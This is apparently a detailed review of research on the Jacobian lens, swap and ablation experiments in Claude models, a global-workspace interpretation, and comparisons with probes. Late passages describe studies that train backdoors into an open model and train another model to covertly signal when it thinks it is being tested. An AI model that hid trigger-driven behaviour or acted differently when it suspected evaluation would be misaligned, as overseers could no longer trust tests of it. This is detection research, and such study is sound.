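Researchers define the J-lens vector for "rugby" by its average effect on the model's score for that word. If they add the vector and the model says it was thinking of rugby, the result may show little more than that they calculated the gradient correctly. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some connection between the lens and verbal report follows "by construction". The experiment could still fail, because the lens averages the effects of small changes over many texts, while the experiment makes a large change on one prompt. But success is weak evidence that the model had been using the concept for anything else.

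Redirecting an unspoken step of reasoning is stronger evidence of causal use. The vector for "ant" is defined without reference to legs or the number six. If replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to "6", and the vector does not contain a hidden "6", later layers must have used the new concept to find a different fact. A direction trained to change the answer, as in distributed alignment search, lacks this advantage and may also work through a pathway that is normally inactive.

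The same objection applies when the model writes a long response. Suppose that removing words such as "fake" from a model's activations changes how it behaves in a safety test. The edit might have removed the model's recognition that it was being tested, or it might only have stopped the model from writing words that would otherwise have influenced the rest of the response. The review finds such experiments less reliable for that reason. A useful control would block the same words in the output without changing the activations.

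### From readable to used

Most of these tests insert something artificial, so even a clean success tells us more directly what the model can do with a representation than what it normally does. A closer test of normal use starts with an ordinary change to the text, such as changing the spider prompt to describe an ant. The researcher could make this change while clamping the coordinates for "spider" and "ant" at their values from the original prompt. If the answer stays at "8", the description must normally affect the answer through those coordinates. If the answer changes to "6", the description can affect it by another route.

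Evidence that a model uses a concept becomes stronger in roughly this order:

1. A readout recovers the concept from new texts, while control readouts do not.
2. Adding or exchanging the concept, at a strength that occurs in ordinary text, changes behaviour more than equally large edits along other directions do.
3. The behaviour changes to what the new concept predicts, including in tasks where the model never says the concept's name.
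4. Removing the concept weakens the behaviour, and the researcher has checked whether later layers compensate.
5. An ordinary change in the text alters the concept's coordinates, and clamping them blocks much of its effect on behaviour, on held-out prompts and with a stated success rate.

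## What verbalisable representations do, and what the model does without them

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the largest set of interventions on J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues ran most of them on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and on Opus 4.5. They number layers by percentage of depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model.

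### Reporting a concept

In the simplest experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". They then used the coordinate swap to replace the chosen item with another from the same category that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. After a swap to "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

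The alternative explanation is that the lens merely shows a decision the model made elsewhere. Anthropic compares this to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The swaps rule this out because they changed the model's answer. They are the least surprising of the results, though, since the lens selects vectors for their effect on what the model says.

Another experiment tests whether a vector just pushes the model to say its word immediately. The researchers told the model that someone might have injected a thought into its activations and asked what it noticed. When they began its reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had also shown while the model was reading the prompt. They then added the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model named lightning only at the point in its reply where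 it identified the thought. In tests of 100 concepts, it named the injected one in most trials. The vector therefore seems to make a word available for the model to use when a question calls for it. The experiment is weaker evidence of introspection, because the prompt had told the model to expect a thought.

The model also has some control over what the lens shows. When asked to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the sentence about the painting, Sonnet 4.5 copied it correctly, and the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". Much of this effect may be priming, since just mentioning a concept in the prompt made it appear almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it did. Telling the model a concept was irrelevant made it appear much less often than just mentioning it did, which is better evidence of control. Forbidding the model to think about the concept had little such effect.

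### Reasoning through an unspoken step

The spider-to-ant swap changed the answer from "8" to "6". Gurnee and colleagues tried similar swaps on 50 prompts with one unspoken step, replacing the intermediate concept with a random alternative from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's top prediction became the answer that fits the new concept. This happened on 54% of the prompts for Haiku 4.5 and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 prompts, the gap between Haiku and the larger models could be due to chance. As described earlier, concept swaps took effect at earlier layers than answer swaps, so they probably didn't work just by inserting the new answer.

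Swaps also redirected plans and translations. Given a first line ending in "night", the model completed a couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". At the start of that second line, the lens already showed "fight". Replacing it with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. On a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". When the researchers replaced them with "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

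A model can work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by computing 21, then 42, then 49. In Opus 4.5, 21 reached the top of the lens output at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers confirmed this order without the lens. To change the value of one step, they added the difference between the average activations for two values. Changing the first step altered the answer only around layer 71, the second around layer 79, and the last only in the final few layers.

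Putting the same number into different steps of Sonnet 4.5's calculation changed its answer in different ways. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. A vector that only pushed the model towards one particular answer could not have done both. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. However, replacing the vector for 4 or 17 with another number's vector had almost no effect, so the model apparently does the first addition without using those vectors.

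### One concept, many questions

If many parts of a model use the same representation of a country, one swap should change the answers to many questions about it. Gurnee and colleagues used the same edit to swap the representation of "France" for that of "China" on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic argues that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer. This assumes that the copies would lie along different directions, because the edit would alter every copy that contained the "France" vector.

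The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each category. Four items per category gave 12 possible swaps for each question, or 192 in total. The answer that fits the new item became the top prediction in 76 swaps, and in 101 when the edit was twice as strong. At normal strength, country swaps like the France example succeeded 42 times out of 48, month swaps sometimes, animal swaps rarely, and number-word swaps never.

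Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations for the failure on number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the number tokens. The successful swaps of 21 and 42 show that number vectors can take part in a calculation, but either explanation could still be right for smaller numbers.

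Most failed swaps occurred where the original concept's vector was only weakly present in the activation before the edit. The method partly explains this, because swapping two concepts' coordinates has little effect when both are close to zero. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps separate representations for different questions.

### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues predicted that a model would need a concept in its J-space to report it or reason flexibly with it, but not for routine processing such as continuing a text. They tested this with two kinds of information that a model needs for both sorts of task.

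One experiment gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks on each of eight passages whose language was obvious but never named, and swapped the language for another at the tokens of the question. The other used 11 passages with lines of roughly fixed width. Its swap covered every position and turned each number in the forties into the corresponding number in the sixties. The table shows one passage from each experiment.

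| Task | Concept in the lens? | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give the length of a line | Yes | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that length | Yes | F | S |
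| Continue with lines of the same width | No | Break at about the right column | Break at the same column |

The other passages gave similar results. "Spanish" and the other language names appeared in the lens about equally often in all four language tasks, so the lens alone wouldn't show which tasks depend on the concept. The swap does, but it changed only the representations at the question. The words of the passage kept their original representations, which the model could have used to continue in Spanish. The experiment therefore shows that the continuation doesn't depend on the "Spanish" vector at the question, but the model might still use that vector elsewhere.

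The line-length swap covered every position, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens output while the model was continuing the text, so the swap had little to exchange and could hardly have changed anything. The main evidence that line breaks bypass the J-space is therefore still this absence of numbers.

The result was similar for grammar. When a passage called for an adjective next, Sonnet 4.5 supplied one, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When the researchers asked the model what part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage.

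A model can also need a concept to avoid naming it. The researchers wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and a visit to the Louvre, which implies France. They asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one, and kept 63 items on which it normally succeeded at both tasks. Removing the vector for the implied concept from layers 38 to 54 barely changed how often the model named the concept when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to name the concept when asked to avoid it. An equally large edit to another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. Removing the vector from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to name the concept under either instruction. The model seems to use the concept in the earlier layers to avoid saying the word and in the later layers to produce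 it.

### Removing the most active vectors

To find out more generally what the J-space is for, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, across a range of layers. They exempted any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would disrupt the model's reasoning rather than its ability to say the answer. They tested three strengths of ablation, each covering a different number of layers.

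On ordinary text, the ablation changed the next-token prediction much less than on multi-step questions. When it did change a prediction, the model usually remained fluent but no longer used information it had to infer, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

The researchers then tested 14 tasks. Five were almost unaffected even by the heaviest ablation:

- multiple-choice exam questions
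- picking the odd one out
- finding an answer in a passage
- judging the sentiment of a text
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical

On seven other tasks, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5. These were multi-step questions, trivia questions, analogies, summaries, translation, writing sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. Its accuracy on the multi-step questions fell to nearly zero.

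The other two tasks used the same arithmetic word problems. The model held up much better when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written working substitutes for the J-space, because the model can read intermediate results back from the text instead of holding them internally.

They interpret the overall pattern as a division between shallow processing and flexible reasoning. But the two groups of tasks also differ in the kind of output they require. In the five tasks where performance held up, the model chose from a few options or copied from the prompt, while in most of the seven where it dropped, the model had to produce its own content. For instance, the model did badly on trivia questions, which may need only one fact, but could still answer multiple-choice exam questions. The exemption for likely next tokens may also have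 failed to protect words that the model was preparing to produce a little later.

Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic". They acknowledge that the label doesn't always match what people do without deliberate focus, and suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing the J-space. That would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. The language and line-length experiments are better tests, because the researchers chose tasks for which the distinction was clear in advance. They can't yet predict whether a model will need its J-space for an arbitrary new task.

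A lighter ablation, limited to layers 38 to 54, changed how models describe experience. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally used words for feelings and sensations. After the ablation it was still fluent, but its descriptions became detached and mechanical. The same happened in Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while other edits of equal size had little effect. The ablation also flattened descriptions of another person's experience, so the effect isn't specific to what a model says about itself.

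### Where the J-space works and how much it holds

Coherent readings appear from about layer 38 to layer 92. In these layers, the lens's scores concentrate on a few words, and the top word often stays the same across nearby positions. In later layers, the readings switch to the next token. These measurements all depend on the lens, so they may show only where the lens works.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for a change at the start of the band that they could measure without it. They blended the input vectors of two country names, A and B, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". If $\alpha$ is the share of A in the blend and $h(\alpha)$ is the resulting activation at some layer, its position between the two pure cases is

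$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h(\alpha)-h(0))\cdot(h(1)-h(0))}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2},$$

which is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In early layers, $s$ rose smoothly with $\alpha$. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them. The test covered 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. About halfway through the model, the J-space component had usually settled on one country even for evenly balanced blends, while the rest of the activation was often still in between. This suggests that the start of the band reflects a real change in the model, although no ordinary text would produce such blends.

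About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time within the band, explaining at most 10% of the variance, but they represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the lens at any one position, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared after the model had read only the first few. The model seems to represent a category through many of its members at once. When the list moved on to a new category, the old words disappeared within a few positions.

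Some tasks compete for this space. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on two concepts while copying a sentence, the two appeared together about as often as expected by chance. When they replaced one concept with a calculation, its answer almost never appeared at the same token as the remaining concept. The answer reached the top five readings in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the model had only the calculation to do.

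### How J-lens vectors spread through the model

If many parts of the model use these representations, its weights should respond to them strongly. For a direction $v$ of length 1, Gurnee and colleagues measured the *gain* of the next layer's MLP,

$$g(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(v)\rVert}{\operatorname{median}_u\,\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(u)\rVert},$$

where $u$ ranges over random directions of the same length. For J-lens vectors, the gain was about 1 before the band and rose to about 10 within it. For the directions that single MLP neurons write to, it stayed near 1 throughout. This is only a rough guide to normal operation, because the calculation feeds each direction into the MLP alone, without the rest of the activation.

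Attention can also carry J-lens vectors from one position to another. The researchers ranked the attention heads in the band by how strongly and faithfully they copy these vectors, then switched off the top 1%. At the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained, compared with 86% when the researchers switched off random heads from the same layers. The next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But in the injected-thought experiment, the model's success rate fell from 54% to 9%. These heads therefore matter much more for reporting a concept from earlier in the text than for ordinary prediction.

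### The global-workspace interpretation

Gurnee and colleagues relate their findings to Bernard Baars's *global workspace theory*, which holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes that work in parallel and mostly without awareness. In this theory, information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to the other processes. A person can then report it and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role in Claude. It holds a small share of the model's information, which the model can report, hold in mind and use for many purposes, while much routine processing goes on without it. They don't claim that the model has the brain's architecture, and they consider the J-space only an approximation of whatever workspace the model has.

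The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version of the theory that specifies how neurons could implement a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the discovery a landmark but list several differences from the brain:

- **Entry.** In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely, which they call *ignition*. They consider this not yet fully demonstrated in Claude. The experiment with blended countries, which Gurnee and colleagues added after the commentary's first draft, partly addresses the point.
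- **Capacity.** Human working memory holds perhaps three or four items, far fewer than 25. The later experiments with word lists narrow this gap, but it is still unclear whether the model's limits resemble human ones.
- **Location.** The theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections, whereas J-lens vectors share the model's ordinary units with everything else.
- **Recurrence.** Signals in the brain circulate and can sustain a thought. In a transformer, they pass through the layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache accept that depth, and the rereading of earlier tokens, may partly make up for this.
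- **Self.** Claude has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting memory in its connections.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested tests from research on human consciousness. One tests whether a subject can connect two events separated in time, which they believe requires conscious access. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the paper, proposed a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of distracting words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's prediction of the last word at longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

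Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, raise a more basic doubt about whether the J-space is one thing in their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They find strong evidence that some representations are available for report and reasoning, but are less convinced that these form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. Different representations might become available in unrelated ways, and the lens would group them together because each affects the model's output. They add that a method that selects influential directions should find vectors with wide effects, which weakens the evidence for broadcasting. A workspace in the theory's full sense would also need specialised modules to connect,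 and the experiments don't show that Claude has any.

All of these experiments concern *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether access consciousness brings subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that anything is left to explain once science has described the processing in enough detail. They think Claude has many of the ingredients that, on a functional view, point to some degree of consciousness. Butlin and colleagues consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from this kind of research, but remain highly uncertain whether the models have any experience.

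## Experiments comparing the Jacobian lens with probes and other lenses

The experiments on Claude relied mainly on J-lens vectors, so they don't show whether a simpler lens or a probe would have found the same representations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also compares the J-lens directly with both, and other researchers published more comparisons in late 2026.

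### Three lenses on the same prompts

One multi-step prompt has the answer "red" and the intermediate concept "Mars". Across the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top word in the J-lens is first "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" sometimes appears further down its list.

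On a prompt containing a protein sequence, the J-lens gave a coherent series of concepts, the logit lens gave mostly noise, and the tuned lens gave the next letter of the sequence. Gurnee and colleagues chose prompts like this one to illustrate how the other two lenses fail, so the examples don't show how often the failures occur.

The researchers built six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The sets cover multi-step facts, associations, multilingual questions, the order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors. Each concept is a single token that does not appear in the prompt and is not the model's next word. The researchers took their readings at one chosen position in each prompt.

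A lens recovers a concept *at k* if the concept is among its top $k$ words at any layer, and *pass@k* is the share of concepts it recovers. The researchers plotted pass@k against the logarithm of $k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If $k$ runs from 1 to $K$ and a concept's best rank is $r$, that concept contributes

$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log K}$$

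to the average, or zero if $r$ is greater than $K$. With $K = 100$, four concepts with best ranks of 1, 3, 10 and 100 contribute 1, 0.76, 0.5 and 0, so the area is 0.57. Moving a concept from tenth place to first counts as much as moving it from hundredth to tenth. Like the count that Yan and colleagues used, the measure doesn't penalise false alarms.

The J-lens had the largest area on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on multi-step facts and associations and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the associations and rhymes. In those two sets, the token after the reading position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that reports the next token reveals little.

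A lens might display the right word and still give a direction that the model hardly uses. The researchers therefore removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept and measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after. On the multi-step tasks, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. This is partly expected because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the output. A large change also may not be the one expected from removing the concept.

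Swaps are a stricter test, because the answer has to match the new concept. In models of three sizes, swapping J-lens vectors produced the matching answer substantially more often than swapping logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors. How the J-lens is constructed explains less of this result, as with the earlier swaps of intermediate concepts.

### Predicting the next token

The order reverses when the test is how well each lens predicts the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens is worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network.

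The J-lens does worse on tests of next-token prediction partly because it includes effects on later text. In a sequence of 128 tokens, only 128 of the 8,256 pairs of source and target positions have the source and target at the same position. These pairs are among the strongest, so they count for more than their number suggests, but the rest still shift the reading towards words that the model might say later, which count as errors in these tests. On the spider prompt, for example, a reading with "spider" at the top would score badly because the next token is "8".

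The J-lens also lacks the constant vector that the tuned lens adds at each layer. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, that constant accounts for nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens. The tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity there, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant, the tuned lens gave almost the same readings as the logit lens. The tuned lens therefore predicts better at these depths by adding the same vector for every text, without extracting more information from the activation.

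Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's poor predictions as a feature, which is reasonable for a tool meant to show intermediate steps. But a lens that produced nonsense would also predict badly, so the evidence for the J-lens has to come from the recovery and swap tests.

How much the choice of lens matters depends on the layer. In the first third of the model, J-lens vectors are almost at right angles to those of the other two lenses, and none of the three gives meaningful readings. Between layers 38 and 58, the average cosine similarity between a word's J-lens and logit-lens vectors rises to about 0.7. The two lenses still seldom agree on the top word in these layers, and the J-lens most often shows concepts here that the logit lens does not. From about layer 62 their readings converge, and in the last few layers all three lenses show the next token.

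### Splitting a concept vector

A probe might find a direction for a concept that the J-lens misses. To test whether such a direction would matter, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it.

To make the vector for a concept, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, saved the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then looked for the combination of 16 J-lens vectors that best matched that vector. This combination, the vector's J-space part, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

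The researchers repeated the experiment in which the model thinks of an item from a category and then names it. This time they swapped either the J-space part of the items' concept vectors or the remainder. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part and 5% when they swapped the remainder. Swapping pure J-lens vectors achieved 88%. The remainder's small effect disappeared when they clamped the relevant J-lens coordinates.

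The injected-thought experiment gave a similar result. Injecting the J-space part made the model report the concept nearly as often as injecting a pure J-lens vector did. Injecting the remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength.

The researchers gave all the edits the same size, which affects what the 59% and 5% mean. The J-space part has 6.5% of the concept vector's variance and about a quarter of its length, so equal sizing made it roughly four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it is in the original vector. The comparison shows that the J-space part has far more effect per unit of length, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size. The clamping result is better evidence on that point, because it indicates that the remainder affects reports only through the J-space.

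### Splitting a probe for an unspoken step

J-lens vectors are most expected to succeed at naming a concept, so Gurnee and colleagues also ran a similar test on reasoning. For each intermediate concept, such as China, they collected prompts with different clues implying the concept and different questions about it. The probe was the average activation over these prompts minus the average over all the concepts. The best combination of 25 J-lens vectors explained about 10–15% of the probe's variance.

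The table shows how often swapping each part changed the model's answer to the one that fits the new concept, across 90 two-step prompts.

| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| Single J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

With 90 prompts, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for the first three rows, so the gap between 61% and 28% is clear, but the first two rows are too close to tell apart. A single J-lens vector, which needs no labelled examples, worked as well as the J-space part of a probe that needed a set of prompts for every concept.

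The remainder did much better here than in the naming experiment, but most of its effect passed through the concept's J-space coordinates. A probe can therefore work as an intervention even if most of its direction lies outside the J-space, and testing only the whole probe wouldn't show which part was responsible.

### Imagined Python and real past tense

The parts inside and outside the J-space can also respond to different things. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code, told it to imagine that the code was in Python, and compared the effect with that of real Python code. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each. On the tokens of the code or text, they measured how strongly the J-lens showed the property's name, such as "python" or "past". They also removed the J-space part of a mean-difference probe for the property and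 took a reading from the rest of the probe.

| Change | Name in the J-lens | Probe without its J-space part |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to imagine the property | Typically rises by several standard deviations | Stays within about one standard deviation |
| Text that really has the property | Rises for some properties, but "past" stays far down the list | Rises by three to six standard deviations |

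This pattern is called a *double dissociation*. The instruction changed the lens's output but not the probe's, which alone could have meant that the probe was less sensitive. Real past-tense text rules that out for verb tense, because it shifted the probe's output by six standard deviations while "past" stayed low in the lens. The two methods must therefore measure at least partly different things. The lens detects what the instruction makes the model think of, and the probe detects a property of the text that the model isn't about to name.

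Part of the first result follows from the method, because the probe with its J-space part removed would hardly respond if the instruction only added the J-lens vector for "python". The experiment itself shows that the instruction changed little else that the probe could detect.

The probe may also have been detecting differences in the tokens themselves, which no instruction could change. Real Python contains different tokens from JavaScript, past-tense verbs have different endings, and capital letters change the tokens too. A probe that compares real examples can rely on those differences, but telling the model to imagine Python doesn't change the tokens it reads. The reading from a probe for a more abstract judgement, such as which language the model takes the code to be in, might have changed.

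### How fair the comparisons are

All of these probes are plain differences of means, which are a weak choice for reading. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, whitening a difference of means greatly improved its readings, although the plain difference was often better for steering. The two splitting experiments are interventions, so plain differences aren't obviously a weak choice there, but better probes may exist.

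*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows how much the fitting method can matter. It compares ordinary least-squares probes with *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty on large weights. The ordinary probes recovered a known quantity almost perfectly, but interventions along them did nothing. As the penalty grew, the readings got steadily worse, while the interventions improved and then worsened. At the best penalty, interventions with the probes mostly had the predicted effects and worked about as well as distributed alignment search. Testing only ordinary least-squares probes would therefore have made all probes look useless for intervention. The template lens, which is a whitened probe, performed about as well as the J-lens on single-token concepts.

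The choice of prompts also favours the J-lens. Every intermediate concept in the six sets is a single token, so the prompts avoid one of the method's main weaknesses. They also don't test a typical probe's ability to target concepts with long names or no name at all.

Gurnee and colleagues built the lens that performed best in their comparison. They tested several versions of it on the same six prompt sets and used the one that was slightly better at recovering concepts. Choosing a version on the same data used to report its results makes it look better than it is. The versions differed little, however, so this can't explain most of the lens's lead.

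The logit lens could also have been stronger. Tuomi describes a simple improvement that needs no second prompt. Before applying the lens, you subtract the average activation of 100 unrelated sentences of the same length. On "My grandmother said that the hot dog was", the ordinary logit lens at layer 28 of Phi-2 gave "more", "better" and "too". After the subtraction, it gave "delicious", "cooked" and "hotter".

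The J-lens might benefit from the same step. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extend the J-lens to models that process images and subtract an average over reference photographs before reading an image. Without the subtraction, the same uninformative words ranked high for many images. A fair comparison would apply it to both lenses.

A stronger comparison would also use the best available form of each method. For probes, it would include whitened and ridge-regression versions and choose the penalty on separate data, once for reading and once for intervention. It should include some concepts with long names and some with no name. It should also test each method on prompts that don't involve the concept, so that false alarms count against the method. For interventions, it should compare edits of equal size and also test them at natural strength.

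Researchers could use a formula proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) to distinguish a probe that found an unused copy of a concept from one whose edits fail for another reason. The formula gives the exact gap between the effect that a probe predicts for an edit and the edit's average effect. One term captures the error in the earlier spider example, where the probe read a coordinate that the later layers ignore. This term measures the gradient along whatever normally varies with the concept but stays fixed during the edit, which in that example is the other coordinate. Researchers can estimate the terms with one backward pass per prompt.

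### Comparisons by other researchers

Independent results on the lenses are mixed. The online tutorial *The Jacobian lens* reran the six prompt sets on Qwen3.5-0.8B and found that the J-lens beat the logit lens on all of them. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found the J-lens worse at all 11 layers tested. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studied the open model Minerva-7B and found that the two lenses disagreed most in the first third of the network. It notes that a count of disagreements doesn't show which lens is right.

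In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared lenses on the practical task of finding *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They trained backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, subtracted the original model's weights from the altered ones, and used each lens to decode the main directions of the difference into words. They scored each lens by how highly it ranked a word that names the hidden behaviour.

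The J-lens gave the word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the rank when all the layers were combined, because it gave high scores to the same unrelated words in many layers. The J++-lens, a refined version that also uses labelled tasks, beat the logit lens in all 12 settings. These results are for weight changes, so they may not carry over to activations.

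The study closest to a direct comparison of the J-lens and probes is *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). They wanted to know whether any method can detect that a model has recognised a test without saying so. Such a method's results normally can't be checked, because nobody knows whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. They therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believes it is being tested, and to mention neither the test nor the symbol in its reasoning.

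They tried ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readings, and *activation oracles*, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about its activations. They built every method on the original model, so none could learn what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUROC for predicting the symbol from the activation just before the model starts to reason. For each method, it shows the version with the highest median.

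| Prompts | Probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real user conversations | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench, tests of evaluation awareness | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers, also tests of evaluation awareness | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The J-lens had the highest median, but Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. The J-lens led the probes by only a small margin, and it had 22 chances to produce a good result while they had ten. The BBH scores deserve little weight, because the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97. On the other three sets, the best probe clearly beat chance only on WildChat, while the J-lens did so on WildChat and EvalAwareBench.

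The symbol is an imperfect label too. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model wrote that a question looked like a test item, but not where it wrote that someone might be testing its intentions. The best probe was trained on both kinds of remark, which may have lowered its score. Because no method could use the symbol for training, the results don't show how well a probe trained on it would do.

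One of the weaker probes was useful for steering, which a comparison based only on readings would have missed. Its direction came from pairs of prompts that described the situation as either an evaluation or real use, and it predicted the symbol no better than chance on every set except BBH. But adding the direction at six layers raised the symbol's frequency on a set of harmful requests from 5% to 41%, and subtracting it reduced the frequency to 0.2%.

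## Replications on open models and corrections to the lens

Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so other researchers can't repeat its experiments on the same models. They have instead tested the J-lens on open models, most of them much smaller, and some researchers have modified the lens.

### Nanda's review and replication

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to review its paper, and shared a draft in advance. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda separates four claims:

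1. Models have a "cognitive space" that stores intermediate results as they compute.
2. The logit lens and the J-lens can both find this space, and the J-lens is better at it.
3. The J-lens is useful in practice, for example in audits of a model's behaviour.
4. The space is analogous to a global workspace.

Nanda accepts the first two, is partly persuaded of the third and takes no strong position on the fourth. Nanda thinks the best evidence for the first comes from changing unspoken steps, such as the planned rhyme and the stages of an arithmetic problem. The arithmetic result is especially convincing because the same order of steps appeared without the lens. Nanda is less sure of the detailed claims about the space's structure, which may have other explanations or not hold in other models.

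The review also questions the evidence that Claude represents concepts in English when it reads other languages. If English tokens have longer unembedding rows, their scores vary more, so they reach the top of the list more often. An English word could then outrank its Chinese equivalent even if the model represented the concept in no particular language.

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, then fitted a J-lens to the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 texts of 128 tokens each. They wrote new prompts suited to the model.

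| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to think about a concept | Moderate success |
| Comparing lens vectors across layers | Similar blocks of layers, but less distinct |
| Multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both readings and swaps |
| Typing errors | Replicated |
| Associations | Poor scores, but relevant words ranked high on inspection |
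| Multi-step facts | Weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda calls this a replication of the core claims, which is generous. The associations scored low, and the researchers counted them as a success only after looking at individual readings. They had a reason to do this, because their prompts accepted just one word as correct. More importantly, rhymes and arithmetic provided some of the best evidence on Claude, and both failed here. Nanda suggests that the cause may be an experimental mistake or the weaker model. The replication therefore supports the lens as a way to read concepts more than it supports the claims about reasoning.

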